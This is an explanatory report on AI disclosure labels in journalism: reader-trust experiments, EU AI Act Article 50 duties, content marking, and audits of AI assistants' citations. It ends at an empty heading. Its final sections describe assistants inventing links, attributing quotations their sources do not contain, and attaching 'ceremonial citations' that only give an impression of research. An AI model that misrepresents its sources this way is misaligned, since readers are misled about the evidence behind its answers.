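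Many people don't register the notice when it accompanies an image. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California. The article carried either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating the picture's origin. The share who asked for the outlet's newsletter ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

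Afterwards, Adena and colleagues asked everyone whether the picture was AI-generated. Of the people who had seen the AI image with its label, 51.6% said yes, but so did 47.2% of those who had seen the real photograph without a credit. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The belief may not have caused this gap, because people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect it of using AI. To try to isolate the effect of the belief, Adena and colleagues used only the changes in belief that their randomly assigned labels had produced. With that method, believing that the image was AI-generated still lowered the outlet's perceived quality, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected them.

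### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the notice. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people believed headlines less when they were labeled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true or written by a human. They concluded that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. One participant in Adena and colleagues' study assumed from the label under the picture that AI had also written the whole article.

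Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider compared wordings in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026). According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those described as "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". How much people knew about AI mattered less than the researchers had expected. The difference between labels fits other studies fairly well. Wang and colleagues told readers that ChatGPT had generated the report and found a penalty, while Prajod and colleagues' one-line notices described AI as a tool that had helped, and trust did not fall.

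The danger is that publishers will choose the mildest words available. "AI-assisted" could describe an article that AI only spell-checked or one that a chatbot wrote and an editor skimmed. If readers trust both equally, the label avoids a loss of trust by not telling them how much of the work AI did.

Listing sources also reduces the loss of trust. Toff and Simon gave some participants a list of links to the articles the AI had used to write its text. The AI notice lowered trust mainly among people who did not get this list. The list did not significantly raise trust by itself, so it seems to have eased a worry that the notice had created. Every list contained real sources, so we don't know whether irrelevant links would have reassured readers as much.

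The reason a publisher gives for using AI also affects how readers react. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. Both groups still trusted the outlet less than people who saw photographs did.

The evidence is inconsistent on whether the effect of a notice depends on the story's topic. Prajod and colleagues found the drop in lifestyle news and cite earlier studies in which it was larger for political news. Toff and Simon found little difference between a story about a film and one about a criminal investigation, but say they had too few participants per topic to be sure. In interviews, people distinguish between topics, and several of Prajod and colleagues' participants thought a one-line notice would be enough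 for unimportant news such as fashion.

In Schilke and Reimann's workplace experiments, disclosing AI use lowered trust every time, but most of the experiments concerned a person whose own effort was in question. Newspaper readers may expect less of that kind of effort from an outlet they don't know, which could explain why the loss of trust is usually smaller in news.

### Three notices for one article

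Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article about the congestion charge, including the forecast that traffic in the zone will fall by 15%. A chatbot summarised the city's consultation paper and drafted the article. A reporter checked the article's figures against the consultation paper, but nobody examined the forecast itself. The newspaper could publish any of these notices.

- **Short notice:** "AI-assisted article."
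- **Process notice:** "We used ChatGPT to summarise the city's consultation paper and draft this article. Our reporter Ruth Adeyemi checked every figure against the paper, and an editor approved the text. This gave her time to interview residents. Read our AI policy here."
- **Evidence notice:** "ChatGPT drafted this article from the city's consultation paper. Ruth Adeyemi checked the figures against the paper, but we have not examined the forecast behind them. The 15% is the transport department's forecast for vehicles entering the zone (page 41). The department proposed the charge. Tell our corrections editor about mistakes here."

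The process notice follows a template from Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, with blanks for the tool, what it was used for, how the newsroom checked the result, the benefit of using it, and a link to the newsroom's policy.

| The reader's question | Short | Process | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the newspaper use AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the AI do? | No | Yes | Yes |
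| Who checked the article, and against what? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why did the newspaper use AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Where does the 15% come from? | No | Partly | Yes |
| What did nobody check? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the forecaster have a stake in the vote? | No | No | Yes |
| Where can I report a mistake? | No | No | Yes |
| Why "traffic will fall" and not "traffic will move to the ring road"? | No | No | No |

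("Yes" means that a reader can find the answer in the notice.)

The process notice gives people most of what they ask for in surveys. In earlier research by Trusting News, 94.2% thought it important to know how journalists would keep their use of AI ethical and accurate, 91.5% wanted to know whether a human had been involved, and 87.2% wanted to know why the journalists had used AI. But a resident who reads the process notice learns hardly anything about whether the 15% is sound. The sentence about checking every figure could mislead the resident, because the reporter confirmed only that the newspaper had copied the number correctly.

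The evidence notice is more useful to someone deciding how to vote, and some readers ask for part of it. Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 21 people for *Transparency is More Than a Label*. Participants wanted references to sources as well as a visible statement that AI was involved. None of these experiments tested using a notice to tell readers what the newsroom did not check. Such a notice would probably lower trust in the 15%, and rightly, because readers would otherwise assume someone had checked the forecast.

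Readers can't learn from any of the three notices why the article leads with falling traffic and leaves out the ring road. The consultation paper may not mention the ring road, or the chatbot may have left it out of the summary. The newspaper could find out by comparing the draft with the consultation paper, but only if someone thought to ask.

### Other designs

Readers often want a short notice with more detail on request. In interviews by Prajod and colleagues, 22 of 34 people preferred the detailed notice and 11 preferred the one-line version. Eight of those 11 suggested adding a link or icon for people who want to know more. Some interviewees compared long notices to cookie banners that people accept without reading. Prajod argues that offering detail on request would resolve the conflict between trust and openness, but the experiment did not test this.

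Some evidence suggests that readers often miss a notice that appears only when they move the cursor over a label. In Trusting News and Benjamin Toff's second experiment, 44% of people noticed this kind of notice, and only 26% did for translated stories. More than 80% noticed one in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. In their first experiment, people were also more likely to notice longer notices. Whatever readers most need to know should therefore be in the part that everyone can see. In the congestion article, that would be "we have not examined the forecast". The page number and the name of the tool could go behind the icon.

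Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, tested designs that show how work was divided between journalist and AI. They collected 69 ideas with the help of ten designers and built four of them: a text notice, a timeline with icons for the journalist and the AI, a timeline of the five stages of making an article, and a small chatbot with a menu of questions. Then 32 people tried all four on articles that were mostly human or mostly AI work.

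People could usually tell which articles were mostly AI work, whatever the notice's design. They found the timeline with journalist and AI icons clearer than the text notice, and most often ranked the text notice last. One participant thought it looked like a legal disclaimer. The chatbot gave the most information, but people found it the hardest to understand and spent longest on it. Nine people didn't notice that moving the cursor over the stages timeline showed more detail.

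Each timeline also misled readers somewhat about how much AI had done. The journalist and AI icons made mostly human articles look more like AI work, perhaps because two icons of equal size suggest equal shares. The stages timeline made mostly AI articles look more human. Both timelines contained accurate information, so Kusters and colleagues warn that the design alone can change what readers think AI did. A publisher that wanted to play down its use of AI could choose the stages timeline without stating anything false.

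Some participants in Prajod and colleagues' study proposed a bar showing the AI's share of the work, such as 30%. The bar would be easy to read, but the percentage would be hard to define because it could measure words, hours or decisions. It also might not reflect the AI's effect on readers, since an AI that wrote only the headline might mislead more of them than one that wrote half of the background section.

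An outlet can also publish one statement about how it uses AI in general, which spares readers the same notice on every article. In the second Trusting News experiment, the notices linked to the outlets' AI policies, and the trust penalty was small or absent. But the experiment also involved real outlets and milder uses of AI, so it is unclear how much the links contributed. A general statement works best for routine tasks such as transcription. Readers of the congestion article couldn't learn from it whether anyone had checked that draft.

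The opposite approach is to label work made without AI. In the first Trusting News experiment, confidence in the outlet was about the same with a "no AI" label as with no notice. An honest newspaper might use the label because readers otherwise have to guess what a missing notice means, and they often guess wrongly. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on warnings about disputed content. People found items without a warning more credible when other items carried one, even after researchers had explained how they assigned the warnings. AI labels can have a similar effect. In one experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims paired with human-made images.

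In American newspapers, a missing notice is currently almost no evidence that an article is free of AI text. Russell and colleagues report that about 9.1% of articles are wholly or partly AI-written and that 3.5% of those carry a notice. If these rates hold in general and no human-written article carries an AI notice, an article without a notice has about an 8.8% chance of containing AI text, so seeing no notice should lower a reader's estimate by only 0.3 percentage points.

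Readers can't verify a "no AI" label, which weakens it as evidence that no AI was used. The newsroom may not be able to verify it either, since it can receive AI-generated text without knowing. An article written by a person can still be wrong.

### Is lower trust a mistake?

If articles made with AI contain more errors, as Russell and colleagues' fact-check suggests, readers who trust them less are responding sensibly. Researchers and publishers nevertheless often treat this trust penalty as a side effect to get rid of. The penalties measured by Wang and colleagues and by Toff and Simon, each about 4% of the scale, are modest compared with the difference in errors that Russell and colleagues found. But nobody seems to have measured how often articles are wrong in newspapers that admit to using AI, which may check its output more carefully than newspapers that hide it.

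Some evidence suggests that readers are drawing a reasonable conclusion. In both Toff and Simon's experiment and the first Trusting News experiment, the penalty was concentrated among people who knew most about how journalists work. These readers know what reporters and editors are supposed to do, so they have more reason to care whether someone did that work. In the Trusting News experiment, extra detail about the process also reassured this group, which is hard to explain if they simply disliked AI.

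By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that an explanation of generative AI removed about two thirds of the penalty, even though it contained no evidence that the technology was accurate. Part of the penalty in 2024 was therefore probably a reaction to something unfamiliar. That part may have shrunk as more people have started using chatbots, so the older experiments are a poor guide to its present size.

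A notice that lowers trust by the right amount on average can still be of little use, because readers need to tell sound articles from unsound ones to rely on each appropriately. An experiment can test whether a notice helps with this only if it includes both true and false items, and most of the experiments described here used a single accurate text. Altay and Gilardi included both, and their label lowered belief in true and false headlines alike.

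Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, got a worse result. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated eight social media posts that GPT-4 had written about food safety and disease prevention, four correct and four false. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red label reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by an estimated 0.71. People rated the correct posts about 0.84 points higher than the false ones without labels, but about the same with them.

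Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem more objective, as if a neutral machine had produced them, and that people in China tend to view AI favourably. Consistent with this, on one of the two topics the label raised ratings of false posts less among participants with more negative attitudes to AI. The bright red warning may also have drawn attention away from the content, which would push ratings of both good and bad posts towards the middle. The researchers had deliberately picked false posts that an earlier group found unconvincing, so their ratings had plenty of room to rise. The study used only eight posts, all on health, so the finding may not apply to political news, but it is still a strong reason to test notices on false articles before requiring them everywhere.

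Readers can't tell from a bare label whether a newspaper checks every AI draft or none, so both kinds of newspaper lose the same amount of trust. A longer notice could help readers tell them apart, but a newspaper can write "a human reviewed this article" whether or not it's true, and readers can't verify it. A newspaper could offer better evidence by publishing how many corrections it makes to articles produced with AI and to those produced without it. Readers could then base their trust on that newspaper's record instead of their opinion of AI in general.

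## When does the law require such a notice?

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required some AI notices since 2 August 2026. Companies and public bodies must state that content came from AI, or that a person is dealing with an AI system, but they do not have to give sources or describe what the AI did. Text needs no visible notice if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

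Whether the law requires a notice depends largely on how authorities interpret a few phrases in the Act. The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. In a covering note, the European Commission (2026) wrote that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The Commission now describes them as adopted on its website, where they are available in more than 20 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

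### Who must tell whom

The Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop and supply AI systems, and to deployers, which use them professionally. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that uses it to draft articles is a deployer.

Providers must design chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems so that people learn, by the start of the first conversation, that they are dealing with AI. Providers are exempt if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the European Commission accepts the exemption only where almost no doubt is left. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the general public does not if children or people who know little about AI may use it. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough notice, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The system must also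 disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

Providers must also mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, in a form that software can read, and give people a way to detect the mark. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty covers summarising a text, but not correcting its grammar, slightly polishing its style or translating it. It also excludes very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, so a score on its own would probably carry no mark.

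Deployers are responsible for visible labels. They must label any deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and the label is required even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A newspaper podcast that uses AI clones of its presenters' voices therefore needs a label, while a picture of an elephant driving a car does not. Deepfakes in obvious satire or fiction also need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

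Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts politics, public services, health, the environment and more or less anything else that people might reasonably debate. One of its examples is a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. (Another duty, to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data, has little to do with news.)

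These definitions leave out some familiar cases. When a resident asks an AI assistant whether a congestion charge would cut traffic, the answer is not "published", because only the resident can see it. Article 50 only requires the company to tell the resident that the assistant is AI and to mark the answer. A local newspaper that prints the same answer may have to label it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything, even a deepfake they post on social media. A volunteer who makes a leaflet alone would probably be exempt for this reason, but one acting for a campaign organisation probably would not. Political advertising also has its own rules.

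Social media platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to keep labels and marks in place, but Article 50 does not require it. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and labelling fakes is one way to do so.

### When human review removes the duty

The exception for reviewed text applies only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception covers only text, so a deepfake needs a label even if the editor-in-chief approved it.

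The European Commission takes human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. This includes checking facts and making sure the sources are trustworthy.

Several common routines do not count as a proper review: checking only spelling and grammar, having an editorial policy, letting a second AI system review the first one's output, and approving a text after a quick skim. If AI makes substantive changes after a proper review, that review no longer counts, and the publisher must treat the result as AI text. This seems to apply even if a person wrote the original.

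Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants the publisher to make the name and contact details of whoever holds it easy to find, though listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough. Readers of an exempt article should therefore be able to find out whom to complain to, but they may not know that AI was used.

### Three cases

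The following hypothetical cases show how the test works.

- **An edited draft.** ChatGPT drafts the local newspaper's article on the congestion charge. A reporter checks its figures against the city's consultation paper, and an editor reads the article closely and approves it.
- **An election-results page.** A news site receives vote counts for each district as officials announce them. A language model turns each count into a short report, which appears on the site within seconds.
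- **A ministry's explainer.** A transport ministry has AI write a web page about new national rules on congestion charges. An official who knows the rules checks every statement. The web team then asks a chatbot to put the page into plainer language and publishes the new version.

| Step | Edited draft | Results page | Ministry's explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI generate or alter the text? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
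| Is the text published to inform the public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the subject of public interest? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did a competent person review the substance? | Probably | No | Yes, but only the first version |
| Does someone hold editorial responsibility? | Yes, the publisher | Yes, the publisher | Yes, the ministry |
| Did AI change the substance after approval? | No | Nobody approved it | Yes |
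| **Must the text carry a label?** | **Probably not** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The edited draft is the hardest to judge, because nobody examined the 15% forecast. The Commission's definition requires fact-checking but doesn't specify how far a checker must trace a claim. If the article attributes the figure to the city's transport department, the newspaper could reasonably argue that the department is a trustworthy source for its own forecast. That argument is weaker if the article presents the 15% as established fact. If the editor only glanced at the draft before approving it, the exception would depend on the reporter's check alone.

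The results page needs a label because nobody reads the reports before they appear. Under the Act, a person would have to review the text that the public sees, so it isn't enough for an editor to test the system for weeks and approve its instructions, or for software to check that the totals add up. The site could avoid the label by having an editor check each report first, though this would make publication somewhat slower. It could also use ordinary software that inserts the numbers into fixed sentences, which probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

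Ministries as well as newspapers can use the exception. One of the Commission's examples is a public safety warning that AI writes and an official approves. This ministry lost the exception when the chatbot reworded the approved page. If the official had approved "drivers with a disability may apply for an exemption" and the chatbot had shortened this to "drivers with a disability are exempt", some readers would drive into the zone without applying and be fined. The ministry can add a label or have the official check the new version, but the check would help those drivers more.

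If the ministry offers the same information through a chatbot, it must make sure users know they are talking to AI. If it had used AI to decide an individual driver's application, separate rules on giving reasons for official decisions would apply.

### The code of practice and the fines

Article 50 doesn't specify what a label should look like or which marking technology to use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (10 June 2026) supplies much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, with one section for providers and another for deployers.

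Deployers who sign the code agree to put an icon or label where people will notice it under normal conditions. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), they must usually embed it in the content so that it stays there when someone shares the content. The EU offers a free set of icons, but signatories may use equivalent labels. An icon, like any short notice, doesn't show what anyone checked. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) mentions spoken disclaimers for audio with no screen.

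Signing the code is voluntary, and the duties in Article 50 apply either way. Signing mainly makes it easier to prove compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the code adequate, so authorities will mostly check whether signatories follow it. Non-signatories must show that their own methods are adequate. The guidelines suggest comparing those methods with the code point by point, and warn that non-signatories may face more requests for information. Authorities may also reduce a fine for a company that has followed the code.

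By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many deployers are small marketing and consulting firms, but they also include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min, several Greek news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. News organisations have less reason to sign than most, because their editorial procedures can already exempt their text.

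The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. A technology company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. A reader who suspects that an unlabelled article had no proper review can do so without having to prove how the newspaper produced it.

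### Too much paperwork or too few notices?

An authority can verify that a review took place only if the publisher can show evidence of it. Journalists' unions object that duties to document editorial work intrude on editorial freedom. Such records might show a regulator who read a story before publication, what they cut and which sources they doubted. Where the government is hostile to the press, the records could expose a confidential source or give officials a pretext to second-guess an editor.

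The final code partly meets this objection. Signatories must have suitable policies for human review and editorial control, but Munch notes that media companies may rely on their existing procedures and professional standards. This will make it harder for outsiders to tell careful editing from a quick skim. A newspaper could keep a basic record of who approved each article and when, which would reveal little about its sources. That record would show whether an AI rewrote the text after approval, but not how carefully the editor had read it.

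Readers have the opposite complaint, that the exception lets publishers disclose too little. Most people in the Trusting News surveys wanted to know about AI use and human involvement, but publishers don't have to disclose either in an exempt article. When an article has no label, readers can't tell whether a person wrote it, someone reviewed the AI's draft, or the publisher broke the law.

There is still a good argument for the exception. If every publisher obeyed the law and labelled only what it had to, a label on a news article would mean that nobody had properly checked it. Knowing that would be much more useful to readers than knowing that AI had played some part. Publishers would also have a reason to check their AI drafts, because a label can reduce readers' trust and checked drafts wouldn't need one. Requiring the same label on all AI text would remove that reason.

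If a newspaper voluntarily puts the standard icon on articles that its editors have reviewed, readers can't tell them from unreviewed articles that carry the same icon on other sites. Newspapers that want to be more open than the law requires should therefore add a few words on who checked the article and what they checked it against.

### How marking works

Unlike labels, the marks that providers must add are meant for software to read. The code relies mainly on signed metadata and watermarks.

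Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. When a model generates an image, the provider's software adds a record that the image came from AI. It also computes a hash, a short value that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the provider signed the record and that nobody has changed the image since. The code does not name a standard for this, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks only C2PA fits the description. C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, can also record later edits to a file.

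A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as tiny changes to many pixels. In text, the pattern has to lie in the choice of words. In a simplified version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half whenever several words would do. Ordinary writing takes about 50% of its words from the favoured half, and watermarked writing might take 65%. In a 200-word article, that means about 130 favoured words instead of 100, and ordinary writing would reach 130 by chance less than once in 10,000 articles. In a 20-word headline, it means 13 instead of 10, and ordinary headlines would reach 13 by chance about 13% of the time. Detection can therefore be fairly reliable for a long text but not for a headline.

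Metadata and watermarks survive different kinds of handling. Suppose the newspaper publishes an AI-generated picture of the future congestion zone. Someone who downloads the original file gets both. Many platforms strip the metadata when they compress an uploaded picture, and a screenshot lacks it because it is a new file. The watermark often survives compression and screenshots, though heavy editing can destroy it. Copying and pasting text removes any metadata but preserves a watermark in the pattern of words. Paraphrasing the text with another chatbot will usually erase that pattern.

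For this reason the code combines the two techniques. Signatories also promise not to remove existing marks from material that people feed into their systems, and to forbid users from deliberately removing marks. They must offer the public a free means of detection. IPTC points out that a fact-checker currently has to upload a suspicious image to each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make it possible to find the right detector without trying them all. Some of the largest companies are already working together, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners. The Act requires the technology to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as is technically feasible, and IPTC believes no existing technology has all four qualities.

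Even a perfect mark would prove only where something came from. If the assistant's answer about the congestion charge carries a watermark, a detector can show that a particular company's model wrote it, but not whether the 15% figure is sound or invented. A genuine photograph of an empty street carries no AI mark, but it is misleading if the photographer took it on a public holiday and the caption says the charge emptied the street. A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but the signer may have been wrong or lying.

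A missing mark proves even less, because the content may come from a person, from a model run on someone's own computer with marking switched off, or from a marked file that has lost its mark. A detector that finds no mark should report only that, not that the content is human-made.

Marking may still weaken the editorial exception in practice. The exception removes the newspaper's duty to label a reviewed article, but not the AI provider's duty to mark the draft. If the editor changed only a few sentences, a reader might be able to use a detector to discover that a chatbot wrote most of the unlabelled article. Being exposed tends to damage trust more than admitting AI use, so newspapers may find it safer to disclose AI use even when the law doesn't require it, especially as detectors become easier to use.

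### China, South Korea and California

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, put more responsibility on platforms. Companies that offer generative AI must put visible labels on content that might confuse the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users that content is, or may be, AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but a platform detects other signs of AI, it must still add a warning. This partly solves the problem of labels lost in copying, but a platform that guesses wrongly will put an AI warning on a person's own work. The rules have no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed.

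South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that supply generative AI products must tell users in advance that the product uses AI, and must label its output, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes. These duties apply to the supplier, so a newspaper that only drafts articles with someone else's chatbot probably has none. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about €18,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

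California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed to 2 August 2026, applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free detector. The act does not cover text, so it would not require a news site to put a notice on the automatic election reports. In the EU, the same reports would need a label at the top.

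## Do the sources shown with AI answers support them?

Although Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require AI answers to give sources, assistants that search the web usually show links. A link offers a justification that readers can check by opening the page, but the page often doesn't support the sentence beside it. In three 2026 audits of Google's AI answers, the linked material supported between 57% and 89% of the statements the auditors checked.

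### From question to link

When a resident asks whether a congestion charge would cut traffic, an AI assistant turns the question into one or more searches. A search engine returns pages, and software selects the passages that look most relevant. A language model then receives the question and the passages and writes an answer. Some systems add links as the model writes each sentence. Others finish the answer first and then look for pages that match it.

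A link added after a sentence is written may support it, but can't show what led the model to write it. A link added during writing isn't reliable evidence of that either, because the model may have drawn on something it learned in training. Outsiders can seldom tell what the model used. Oumi, an AI start-up that has tested AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, points out that Google may use parts of a page beyond the passage it links to, or pages it doesn't list.

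Each step can go wrong. The search can miss the right page or return an old one. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes an answer in which Microsoft's Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and linked to a BBC article from 2006. A current page can also be the wrong one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a BBC Hindi article that put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered from those. Such an answer matches its source, so a reader who checks the link will find nothing wrong.

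A model can link to the right page and still write something that isn't on it. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's answer linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. A model can also present an opinion as fact. The EBU study includes a Copilot answer that called NATO membership the best security guarantee in modern history, without mentioning that this was a politician's view in a Czech radio interview.

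Finally, the link itself can be wrong. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of this in Columbia Journalism Review, titled *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task should have been easy, because a Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

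The tools nevertheless invented links and credited syndicated copies of articles on other sites instead of the originals. Crediting a copy deprives the original publisher of readers, and a correction to the original may never reach the copy. The tools were also bad at declining to answer when they couldn't find the article, and the paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citation. The test measured how well the tools could identify a text, but not whether their links support the answers they write.

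### Two ways to measure support

Researchers mostly use two measures of support, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits to Liu and colleagues. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose the assistant's answer about the congestion charge contains eight factual statements and ten links:

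- Five statements have one link each, and each page supports its statement.
- One statement has three links, two to pages that support it and one to an irrelevant page.
- One statement, that shops would lose no business, has two links to pages that don't mention shops.
- One statement, that traffic would fall by 15%, has no link.

The links support six of the eight statements, so recall is 75%. Seven of the ten links support their statement, so precision is 70%. The company could raise precision to 100% by removing the three bad links, but recall would stay at 75% and the reader would still have no evidence for the 15%. Attaching a dozen pages to every sentence might raise recall, but it would lower precision and leave the reader with far more to check.

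Some researchers instead report the share of answers in which the sources support every statement, which gives a much lower figure. If each answer contains eight statements, and each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only 43% of answers will be fully supported.

An answer can score perfectly on all these measures and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's AI Overview listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory, which his post fully supported. The measures also don't detect omissions, so an answer about the congestion charge could score 100% without mentioning that traffic might move to the ring road.

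### The broadcasters' study

For the EBU study, 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked 30 common questions based on what people had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some broadcasters also added questions about local news. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The assistants produced the answers in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated about 3,000 of them.

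The journalists rated each answer on its accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether it separated opinion from fact, and on whether it added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer with no direct link also counted as having a significant sourcing issue.

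Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%).

| Answers with significant issues | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
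| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Direct quotes (where used) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |

Gemini produced a quarter of the answers but 57% of the answers with significant sourcing issues. About 18% of the other three assistants' answers had such issues. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

Part of Gemini's result may come from the instruction to use the broadcaster's material. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a named broadcaster or other source incorrectly or unverifiably, often by writing a phrase such as "according to CBC News" but linking to a different site. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. EBU suggests that Gemini followed the instruction only in its wording. People who don't add such an instruction, which is most people, may see fewer of these credits. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific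 page, which is a serious problem whatever the cause.

The journalists also found links to pages that didn't exist and to pages that didn't contain the claim. Some answers relied on satire. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed quotations to a trade union and the city council that don't appear in any of the articles it cited. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but didn't use six of them, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that only give an impression of research.

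Checking a single answer could take a journalist several hours, and few readers will do that. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on the links at all.

### Were the broadcasters fair judges?

The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for audiences. The foreword to their report raises concerns that AI answers may be drawing people away from publishers, and calls for more control over how AI companies use news. Their journalists may also have judged answers more harshly when they misrepresented their own organisation. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU accepts that this may be partly because people used the scale differently.

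The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, and a second team checked whether each significant issue had clear evidence behind it. The broadcasters also lifted their technical blocks on AI tools during the test, which probably helped the assistants. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against any one company, but the journalists could still have been biased against AI answers in general. Preventing that would have required them to rate some human-written answers as well, without knowing which were which.

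The objection is strongest for context and tone, where journalists may reasonably disagree about what an answer needed. It is much weaker for sourcing, because anyone can open a link and check whether it works and whether the page contains the claim. Researchers who have no news audience to lose have since found similar problems.

The study's age is now a bigger limitation than the broadcasters' interests. In July 2026, the EBU called for AI companies to be more accountable. Advanced Television's coverage, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still quoted the 45% figure, which described free products from more than a year earlier.

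### Audits from 2026

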